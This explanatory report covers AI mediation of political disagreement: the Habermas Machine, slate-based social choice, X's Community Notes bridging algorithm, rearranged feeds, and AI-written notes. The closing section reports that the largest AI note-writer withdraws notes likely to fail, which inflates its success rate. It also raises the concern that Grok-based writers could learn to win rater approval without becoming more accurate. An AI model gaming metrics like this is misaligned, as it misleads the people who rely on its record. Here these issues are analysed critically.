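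| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit did not change. Brexit had divided the UK into lasting political camps, so it is probably the best test here of whether the system can bring opposed groups together. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this could be chance. The researchers found no consistent shift in views on the retirement age or the value of the internet.

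People can also move in the same direction without becoming less divided. On prisons, an existing majority grew, but on asylum, a minority view became a bare majority, which could leave the country as divided as before.

Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the left, so the LLM might have been steering people. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards a position moved towards it more than other groups did, and found no clear relationship. But that check compares groups with each other, so it could easily miss a slant that affected every group's statements equally, which is the most worrying kind in a shared intermediary.

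### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as a required outcome of discussion, so a session can't end with the group concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also argues that this misreads Habermas, who thinks people should enter a discussion open to reaching agreement but calls consensus "unattainable" and wants every outcome to remain open to challenge.

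Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, take a broader view of common ground. A group's statement could set out what its members agree on and what they still dispute, giving them an agenda for the next discussion. Members might also accept a result they dislike because they consider the process fair. The statements are nonbinding proposals that people can reject.

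This answers part of the objection. An LLM can write a good account of a disagreement. But the researchers trained this system to write statements that people endorse, and people may be less likely to endorse one that dwells on the most painful point of dispute.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the researchers set the agenda. An LLM generated the questions from examples they had written, and they removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that the system doesn't require this, since participants could choose their own questions. But it limits the results, because the groups may never have discussed some of the bitterest disputes.

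### Opponents who never argue

Participants write two short texts and vote on some statements, but can't question each other or answer a challenge. Palomo Hernández therefore thinks they are not deliberating at all. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a similar point in *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computer science magazine CACM. Sætra argues that friction between people is a large part of how democracy works, because emotional reactions help them understand what the others value.

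In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying about how the others will react. In surveys after the original experiments, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the researchers accept that the process may do little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other.

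None of the experiments compared the Habermas Machine with a real conversation, so they don't show whether it works better than one. Even the people who rated each other's opinions couldn't argue about them. Conversation may be much harder to beat than silent reading, since deliberative polls narrowed the party gap.

An earlier experiment used AI to help opponents talk to each other directly. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to rephrase their messages. One version was more polite, one restated the other person's point, and one acknowledged the other person's view as legitimate. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

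The suggestions changed the tone of the messages but not their topics. Among pairs who chatted long enough to get at least one suggestion, the partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better. They also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to opponents in general. Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the assistant, and the researchers found no effects almost three months later.

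Argyle and colleagues saw this as a success because they had wanted to improve the conversation without changing anyone's views. The Habermas Machine changed some people's positions, but its main results don't show whether participants came to like or respect each other more.

### What the wording can hide

In the CACM commentary, Sætra also asks whether the Habermas Machine just finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the real tensions unresolved. A phrase such as "fair but firm immigration rules" might please everyone because each side reads it differently. Sætra adds that people may examine a statement less critically if they think the AI that wrote it is neutral.

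Participants' positions on the original questions moved a little on average, which suggests that the system did more than find clever wording. But participants reported no change in their view in about 60% of rounds, and in 67% they said that the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some of them probably just found the statement better written, and others may have found it vague enough to fit what they already thought.

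One way to test whether both sides agree on a policy or only on its wording would be to ask them, after they endorse a statement, what it would mean in particular cases. If they all support "fair but firm" rules but disagree about which asylum seekers those rules would admit, they agree only on the wording.

### More people, vaguer statements?

Tessler and colleagues organize their 2026 paper around what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard for a democracy to have many people take part, think carefully, and have an equal say, because pursuing two of these aims tends to hurt the third. A national vote includes everyone equally but doesn't require much thought. A deliberative poll gives a small group equal voices and time to think but is hard to extend to millions.

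An AI mediator could make careful discussion cheaper to run, so more people could join. The paper describes a hypothetical town with 1,000 participants at 100 online tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole town. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking whether one text fairly reflects 1,000 opinions. But a view held by two people at every table might not win at any of them, and would then be passed on only if the tables' statements mentioned it.

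Counting votes equally is not enough to give participants equal influence. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. Participants may also misstate their opinions to pull the statement their way. They had little to gain from this in the experiments, but they would have more reason to do it if a real policy depended on the statement.

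The quality of the discussion is the weakest point. Unlike many citizens' assemblies, the sessions had no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that crime is rising, they may all endorse a statement based on that belief. The 2026 paper suggests adding an AI assistant that first gives participants reliable information, but then everyone would depend on that assistant being right.

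The researchers also worry that statements for large groups will become short and bland. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found some support for this on a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions, write opinions, and propose and rank group statements while the user is away. The study compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten discussions, with two LLMs as judges.

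The website's own method, in which agents write the candidates and the Schulze method picks the winner, produced the most representative statements. But on a scale from 1 to 5 for how easily someone could act on them, a GPT model gave these statements only 2.2 and a Claude model 1.5. Statements from a single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. How much being specific reduces representativeness may depend on which model is judging. When both models compared the specific statements with those of an LLM that had not been told to be specific, the GPT model found the specific ones more representative in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the Claude model in 87%.

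Handing the discussion to agents caused other problems. Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes alone than when they first interviewed the user about the topic, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Opinions from agents that ran outside the website, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another. Some of the agreement among agents may therefore come from how LLMs tend to write, not from what their users think. Users could correct an opinion written in their name, but only 8 of 91 did.

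### Several statements instead of one

A group may not need a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to write a slate, a short list of statements that represents a population's views in proportion to how common they are. If 100 people get five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them.

The LLM predicts how well a given statement would represent a given person, and it writes new statements for a chosen number of people. To write one for *r* people in a group, it looks for the text that makes the *r*-th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. If *r* equals the size of the group, the result is a consensus text that suits even the least satisfied member as well as possible. If *r* is 1, the text may suit one person perfectly and nobody else. For a slate of five statements, the method sets *r* to 20. It finds a statement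 that suits 20 people well, sets those people aside, and repeats the process with the others.

The slate has to meet a condition called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements. Write *u*ᵢ(α) for how well statement α represents person *i*, and ω(*i*) for the statement on the slate that the method matches with that person. Each statement gets an equal share of the people, give or take one. The slate meets the condition if there is no group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, no possible statement α and no level θ such that:

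*u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ and *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for everyone in *S*

In the example, if one possible statement would represent a group of 20 people "excellently", then at least one of those 20 must get a statement that represents them at least that well. The method therefore can't ignore a united group completely, but the guarantee is weak because the other 19 may still do worse. The proof also assumes that the LLM does both its jobs perfectly, so the researchers tested separately how well it does them.

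The researchers tried the method on abortion, where a single statement would probably be either vague or unacceptable to many people. They collected the opinions of 100 Americans, used them to produce five statements, and matched each statement with 20 people from a new group of 100. In the new group, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

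A list can still mislead if it gives a common view and a rare one the same space. If 90% of people support a law and 10% oppose it, one paragraph for each side makes the two views look equally common. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), therefore takes the length of each statement into account, so that the space given to a view reflects how many people hold it.

With a slate, opposed groups can find common ground by accepting that the list fairly describes what people think, even if they don't endorse each other's statements. The abortion trial didn't show that they would accept this, since the 84% were judging how well their own statement fitted them. A slate can also show a legislature which positions have support and how much, but the legislature would still have to choose a single compromise text to pass a law.

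## How does bridging-based ranking find agreement, and what does it leave out?

In the experiments on joint statements, an AI wrote the text and people voted on it. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm picks those that appeal to people who usually disagree. Twitter, now X, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. AI accounts have also written some of the notes since late 2025, but most research covers earlier years.

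### Predicting who will like a note

The algorithm has no information about the volunteers' politics, so it has to work out from the ratings alone who usually disagrees with whom. It does this by trying to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, write the prediction for rater *r* and note *n* as:

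predicted rating = β0 + βn + βr + θn·θr

- β0 is a baseline, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- βr is the rater's leniency. Some people rate almost everything as helpful.
- θr is the rater's position on a line, with people who tend to disagree at opposite ends.
- θn is the note's position on the same line. If the note and the rater are on the same side of zero, the product θn·θr raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.
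- βn is the note's tendency to get good ratings wherever the rater stands. X shows the notes with the highest βn.

The line's meaning comes entirely from the ratings. The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and if raters keep splitting the same way over many notes, that split becomes the line. In the United States, it roughly matches the left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and almost 95% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. In all 13 countries they studied, the line followed the main political divide, although in Japan and Brazil it also reflected how people felt about elites.

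Suppose the baseline β0 is 0.2, every rater has average leniency (βr = 0), and raters stand at either +1 or −1. A partisan note and a bridging note might then look like this:

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| βn | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| θn | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at +1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average if 90% of raters are at +1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

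For the partisan note, a rater at +1 gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9, and a rater at −1 gives 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.3. (The formula doesn't keep predictions between 0 and 1, so a negative number means a confident prediction of "not helpful".) If 90% of the raters are at +1, both notes average 0.78, and a system that counted votes could not distinguish them. But βn is five times as high for the bridging note. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a note needed a βn of at least 0.40 to appear, so X would show only the bridging note.

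### What if only one side has voted?

If everyone who has rated a note stands at +1, good ratings could come from broad appeal (βn) or from partisanship (θn), and there is no way to tell which from the ratings alone. Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the algorithm at Twitter, therefore made it favor partisanship as the explanation. The algorithm minimizes its prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on the β terms as on the θ terms.

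Suppose all the raters at +1 call a note helpful and nobody else has rated it. The baseline explains 0.2 of each rating, which leaves 0.8. The fit with the smallest penalty puts five sixths of that into θn, making θn about 0.67 and βn about 0.13, far too low for the note to appear. If an equal number of raters at −1 also call it helpful, partisanship can no longer explain the ratings, because any θn that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other. So θn drops to zero and βn rises to 0.7 or more.

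A high βn doesn't mean that most people on each side approve. In the same example, if everyone at −1 likes a note but only 40% of those at +1 do, βn is still above 0.40. Something similar happened in Twitter's own survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

The 2022 version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than two thirds of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of all raters. The filter keeps out vandals, but it can also remove people who honestly and persistently disagree with the consensus, which makes consensus easier to find among those who remain.

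### Do the notes that appear do any good?

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets with or without a note. People who saw a note that the algorithm rated highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had found a 41% reduction, compared with 22% for notes that had simply won 84% of the votes. But the designers had used that survey to choose their algorithm, so 26% is the safer estimate.

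The notes had much less effect on whether people called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accepted that the specific claim was wrong but felt that the tweet expressed some larger truth. If they are right, both sides can accept the fact in a note and still disagree as much as before about what it means.

Outside researchers have also found that the notes X displays agree closely with professional fact-checkers' verdicts, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The two systems overlap, since some notes cite fact-checkers' articles. Only 3.5% of proposed notes did so, but X displayed 21% of those, and 27% when the writer leaned right.

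A note may also persuade people who would ignore a simple flag. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compares notes with simple flags from expert fact-checkers. When a misleading post suited their own side, Biden supporters were 2.4 percentage points more likely to see it as misleading with a note than with a flag, and Trump supporters were 4.5 points more likely. Part of the advantage probably comes from the note's explanation, which a simple flag lacks.

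Notes also slow the spread of posts, but they usually arrive late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that got a note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way until then, but whose proposed notes never appeared. In the two days after a note appeared, it cut new reposts by 46% and new likes by 44%. Over the whole life of the post, it cut reposts by only 12% and likes by 13%, because most of the sharing had already happened. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, half of the notes that appeared in early 2025 did so more than 15 hours after the post. Half appeared less than five hours after someone wrote them, so much of the delay came before there was a note to rate.

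### Most notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analyzed all 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025, with 135 million ratings. Of the notes that called a post misleading, only 12% ever appeared. Raters agreed that another 3% were unhelpful. The remaining 85% remained undecided, either because too few people rated them or the raters split. Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks in all four countries they checked.

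| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, by contrast, appeared 39% of the time.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that this gap follows from the rule itself. If equal numbers of raters sit at −1 and +1, and everyone at −1 calls an accurate note helpful while everyone at +1 calls it unhelpful, the same baseline as before gives a θn of about −0.5 and a βn of no more than 0.3, so the note stays hidden. An inaccurate note with the same ratings would get the same score, because accuracy affects the score only through how people rate the note. The more a topic divides people along the main political line, the more of the ratings θn accounts for and the less is left for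 βn. Notes about cryptocurrency scams don't have this problem, because few people have a political reason to defend a scam.

X could require less agreement between the two sides and show more political notes, but more of those notes would have the trust of only one side. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, describes this as a central tension in the model, because the features that make notes credible also limit them on polarizing subjects.

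More recent figures are no better. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that between September 2025 and March 2026, 8.9% of human-written notes appeared. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard looked for notes on false election claims on X before the November 2026 midterms. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the claims had no note, and only 13 posts had one. The remaining 6.9% matches the figure in the table only by coincidence, because NewsGuard counted false claims, including any that nobody had written a note about, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted notes.

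Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a similar system that uses X's published algorithm as its starting point. The midterms were the system's first nationwide US election. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that volunteers corrected politicians but behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

### Sixty notes about one false claim

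A low display rate doesn't prove that the rule hides good notes. People may write worse notes during elections, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the hidden notes were accurate. A rumour from Los Angeles is a useful case because its facts were easy to establish.

On June 3, 2026, the night after the city's mayoral primary, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. A minute later it added votes for a second group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. Someone took a screenshot between the updates, and posts spread across X claiming that Pratt had received none of 24,000 ballots. County records contradicted the claim, and a federal prosecutor from Trump's Justice Department who reviewed them called it false.

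In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, but none of the 60 appeared. Nearly all of the accurate notes had plenty of ratings but no consensus. DiResta concludes that when one faction is motivated to believe a claim, its disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

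The same rule also hid eight notes that defended the rumour. It kept X from endorsing a falsehood but left the falsehood uncorrected. DiResta also points out that the people who rate a note are mostly those who came across the post, so the raters may have been an unusual mix. With millions of views, though, there should have been enough people from both sides to settle a question this simple.

Professional fact-checkers would probably have labelled the posts in 2020, as DiResta says. Many people who believed the rumour would have dismissed the label as biased, but a note that needs their approval may never appear on the posts.

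### Agreement that doesn't last

A note can also disappear after it has been displayed, because people keep rating it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. X later stopped displaying 30% of them. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by accounts with many followers.

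Once a note appeared, the number of ratings rose by 39%. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable and those who usually disagreed became less favourable, especially for notes that later disappeared. The second group gave only about 8% of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance, but the algorithm gives extra weight to their approval.

Chuai and colleagues blame partisan rating more than poor notes. When they reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the lost notes' scores rose the most. That is weak evidence, since removing a note's critics will usually improve its score even if they were right. Their stronger evidence is that opponents also turned against notes citing high-quality sources, which is hard to explain if they were only rejecting bad notes.

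Some of the voting is organized. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim appeared within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note was gone. Reporters found at least 20 similar requests from this Telegram channel and one other. They can't show that the campaign caused the note to disappear, but when a note needs approval from both sides, organized objectors have an obvious way to try to block it.

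### Why do Republicans get more notes?

Republicans are corrected more often than Democrats even when a correction needs approval from both sides. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that of 19,569 English-language notes that raters had found helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Some conservatives have long accused professional fact-checkers of bias, and both Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg gave this as a reason to replace them. The finding suggests that such bias doesn't fully explain why Republicans are corrected more often.

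Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading posts. Posting volume doesn't seem to explain this, since Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of tweets. Another possible explanation is that Democrats outnumber Republicans among the volunteers and mostly write notes about their opponents. Renault and colleagues answer that a bridging rule should then shrink the imbalance, but it grew. Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of helpful ones, because 10.4% of those notes were rated helpful, compared with 6.8% of notes on Democrats' posts.

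This is a good answer to the charge that the raters were biased, but it is weaker evidence about who shares more falsehoods, because raters can only approve notes that someone has written. If left-leaning volunteers search harder for opponents' mistakes, more of those mistakes will get a valid note, and the bridging rule can't correct for mistakes that nobody looked for. Chuai and colleagues consider it an open question whether such gaps come from what people choose to check or from how much misinformation each side shares.

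Deleted posts and differences in how partisan each side's false claims are could also distort the count. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in success rates, 12.9% for right-leaning users and 8.3% for left-leaning ones, but only among posts that still existed. Users delete about a third of their posts that get a visible note, and if people on the left do so more often, deletions account for part of the gap. The notes that succeed also deal with less divisive political content. If one party's false claims are more partisan than the other's, the rule will miss more of them, and nobody knows which party that would be.

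### From corrections to whole feeds

The same idea can decide the order of posts in a feed. An engagement-based feed puts the posts that attract the most attention at the top, even if half the audience hates them. A feed based on what *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls diverse approval would instead rank posts highest when both parties like them.

Bridging-based ranking favours subjects that nobody argues about when it is applied to everything at once. Suppose 80% of each party like a video of a rescued dog, while the best available article on abortion pleases 60% of one party and 40% of the other. The video ranks above the article, and so does nearly everything else unrelated to abortion. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple bridging rule brought up links from better-quality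 websites, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The paper suggests taking the topic into account. A feed could, for instance, compare articles on abortion only with each other, so that the subject keeps its place in the feed and the most widely respected article on it comes first.

In June 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that X was testing a way to highlight posts popular among users who normally disagree. Researchers have since tested the separate question of whether such feeds reduce hostility. They did this without the platforms' help, by writing browser extensions that rearrange what people see.

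### Do rearranged feeds reduce hostility?

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change the X feeds of American partisans for a week during the 2024 election campaign. An LLM scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and marked those with at least four. The extension pushed marked posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and added more of them in another, with 529.

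People who saw less of this content felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The plausible range for the first effect is about 0.2 to 4.1 points. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties, and the researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how much they shared. The extension demoted hostility but, unlike bridging, did not require a post to appeal to both sides to stay near the top.

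*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings, including one based on diverse approval, on a much larger scale. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 Americans each saw either one of these rankings or the platform's own when they used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100, with people feeling warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side. On the study's broader index of affective polarization, the change was a tiny 0.027 standard deviations.

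Only two of the five rankings had a significant effect on their own. One ranked compassionate and thoughtful posts higher and insults and outrage lower. The other added articles from reliable news organizations of varied political leanings. The diverse approval ranking, which replaced political posts with ones that both parties would value, had an effect in the same direction, but it was not significant. This ranking also reduced the time people spent on X, whereas the other four seemed to increase it.

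This result is disappointing for bridging, but the evidence is limited. An LLM predicted what the average Republican and the average Democrat would like, so approval from actual Republicans and Democrats wasn't required. The five methods also had broadly similar effects, and the study may have been too small to detect differences between them.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because they could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and because politicians and journalists might write less divisive posts if those did better. This is reasonable but untested, and earlier experiments give some cause for caution. Large trials on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarization from changes such as a chronological feed. Stray and colleagues report that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues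 (2026) also found no change in affective polarization when they switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

The feeds made people slightly less hostile without giving them more facts in common. None of the five rankings improved people's knowledge of the news, even the one that added news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The note experiments changed what people believed about particular claims, but did not measure how they felt about each other.

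### Polis

Polis applies bridging to public consultation. Several governments have used the online platform to inform policy on polarized topics, according to Nieman Lab. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. It then highlights statements that have support in every group, so one with 70% support in both of two groups would rank above one with 90% in the first and 20% in the second. Community Notes uses similar mathematics but places raters along a continuous line instead of sorting them into groups. Unlike the Habermas Machine, Polis doesn't need an AI to draft a compromise, because it looks for statements by participants that others already accept. It finds agreement on opinions and proposals, but as with the Habermas Machine, the voting doesn't check facts.

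### What does approval from both sides say about truth?

Raters on opposing sides usually misjudge notes for opposite reasons. A Republican has little partisan motive to approve a correction of a Republican politician, so when Republicans do approve it, the most likely explanation is that the correction is good. Approval from both sides is therefore better evidence of a note's quality than the same number of votes from one side. This is consistent with the finding that displayed notes mostly agree with professional fact-checkers.

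A missing note, on the other hand, is almost no evidence that a claim is true. Suppose that half of the election claims on X are false, and that notes appear on 7% of the false ones, as in NewsGuard's check, and on none of the true ones. A claim without a note would then have a 48% chance of being false, compared with 50% for all the claims. Readers who take a missing note as a sign of approval will be badly misled, especially on the subjects that divide them.

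Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. βn captures everything about a note's appeal that the political line doesn't explain, including accuracy, clear writing, a polite tone and agreement with what everyone already thinks. Wojcik and colleagues recognized that a poorly sourced note may do well by appealing to "taken-for-granted ideas or assumptions". Bridging cancels out mistakes that divide left from right, but not mistakes that both sides make. If most raters in both parties believed the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, a note repeating it could earn a high βn, while an accurate correction might fail with both sides.

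## What happened when AI began checking facts on X?

Until September 2025, people wrote all the Community Notes on X. X then began letting AI accounts write them too, under the same rule that a note appears only if human raters who usually disagree find it helpful. For six months before that, users had also been tagging Grok under posts to ask "is this true?" Grok answers publicly, and nobody has to approve its answers.

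### AI writers and human raters

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and was written by people who work on it at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. X gives each AI writer lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or in less direct ways, such as asking Grok whether the post is true. The AI looks for evidence and drafts a note, which raters see labeled as AI-written. A new writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit on notes depends on how raters received its earlier ones, and can reach 500.

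R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 24 active AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On politics, where most notes stay hidden because they need approval from both sides, X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones.

R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", which ignores notes that never got a verdict:

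verdict success rate = notes rated helpful ÷ (notes rated helpful + notes rated unhelpful)

By this measure, AI writers scored 88.8% and humans 68.5%. R Street treats the rate as a sign of quality because a note that too few people have rated may still be good. But the rate leaves out about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human ones. The omitted notes aren't a random sample, because they include notes that split raters along party lines. Such a note may not count against its writer, even though dividing people along party lines is the failure a shared intermediary most needs to avoid.

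A writer can also raise its rate by deleting notes that are doing badly. Suppose raters would approve 10 of a writer's notes and reject 5, a rate of 67%. If the writer deletes four of the five before they are rejected, the rate rises to 91%, though its notes are no better. According to Miller and colleagues, the largest AI writer checks its ratings every minute and withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but it also makes the writer's record look better.

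The choice of posts may matter even more. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months, starting in November 2025, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% | R Street Institute |
| Shown, political notes | 15.8% | 5.7% | R Street Institute |
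| Verdict success rate, all notes | 88.8% | 68.5% | R Street Institute |
| Shown, notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | Li and Bakker |
| Verdict success rate, same posts | 92% | 81% | Calculated from Li and Bakker |

Human notes on these posts appeared twice as often as human notes usually do, and as often as AI notes across the whole platform. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, and notes on such posts seem more likely to appear, whoever writes them. Much of the gap that R Street found may therefore be due to differences in the posts rather than in the writers.

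Li and Bakker's comparison is unfair in the other direction, to the AI notes. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts that had both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes only 22, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker therefore also looked at how individual raters had scored the notes, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. AI notes therefore did at least as well as human notes with all three groups, but most of their advantage came from the left and the centre.

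Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still scored slightly higher than volunteers' notes (0.21 versus 0.18), but the difference in how many would have appeared was small enough to be due to chance. The results suggest that an AI writer can match or slightly beat volunteers on the same post, but they don't show that it doubles a note's chances of appearing.

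### Who writes the notes now?

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all notes that X showed, according to Indicator, a news site that covers digital deception. X ran most of these accounts itself. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts belonging to X wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September, and 55% of all notes that appeared. Indicator had described the people behind AI accounts as hobbyists and researchers, and R Street had believed that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive ones.

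These accounts use a program called the Community Writer, which runs on two versions of Grok. In four weeks of June, it drafted about 240,000 notes. Automatic filters discarded most of them, X submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, and raters approved about 3,600. DiResta calls this 9% success rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and worse than that of some of the busiest humans. The Community Writer dominates mainly because it writes so many notes.

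X's engineers stress that their program uses the same public interface as everyone else's and obeys the same limits. That is true, but as DiResta points out, outsiders have to pay to use Grok or to search posts on X, while X doesn't.

Twitter created Community Notes partly so that the company would not decide what counts as misinformation. X now writes most of the corrections that people see, although volunteers can still reject them and write notes on posts that the AI misses. In June, 30% of the posts with a visible note had received no AI notes, while 42% had received no human ones. But a political slant in how the Community Writer chooses posts would now affect a large share of corrections, and the raters could not make up for it.

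The program could also make approval from both sides weaker evidence of accuracy than it was when volunteers wrote the notes. One of its Grok models learned from notes that raters had liked, another predicts whether a draft will pass, and a separate model selects which notes to withdraw. Since raters reward more than accuracy, the program could get better at predicting their approval without getting more accurate, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

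### Where AI notes get their facts

Every AI note in R Street's data included at least one link, compared with 88% of human notes. The AI writers relied heavily on Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press, and on professional fact-checkers such as Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. Human writers most often linked to pages on X and to a service that detects cryptocurrency scams. So X's notes system, which Meta copied when it dropped its American fact-checkers, now depends a good deal on fact-checkers' work.

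The AI needs journalists and fact-checkers partly because it can't open many of the original sources. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook within the hour, but the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation somewhere it can read.

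AI writers are also poor at telling when a post needs no correction. When raters called an AI note unhelpful, they gave "note not needed" as a reason 51% of the time, compared with 42% for human notes. R Street describes one case in which an AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. On the most partisan subjects, good sources may make no difference to whether a note appears. Both AI writers and volunteers submitted notes on the Los Angeles ballot rumour, but none appeared.

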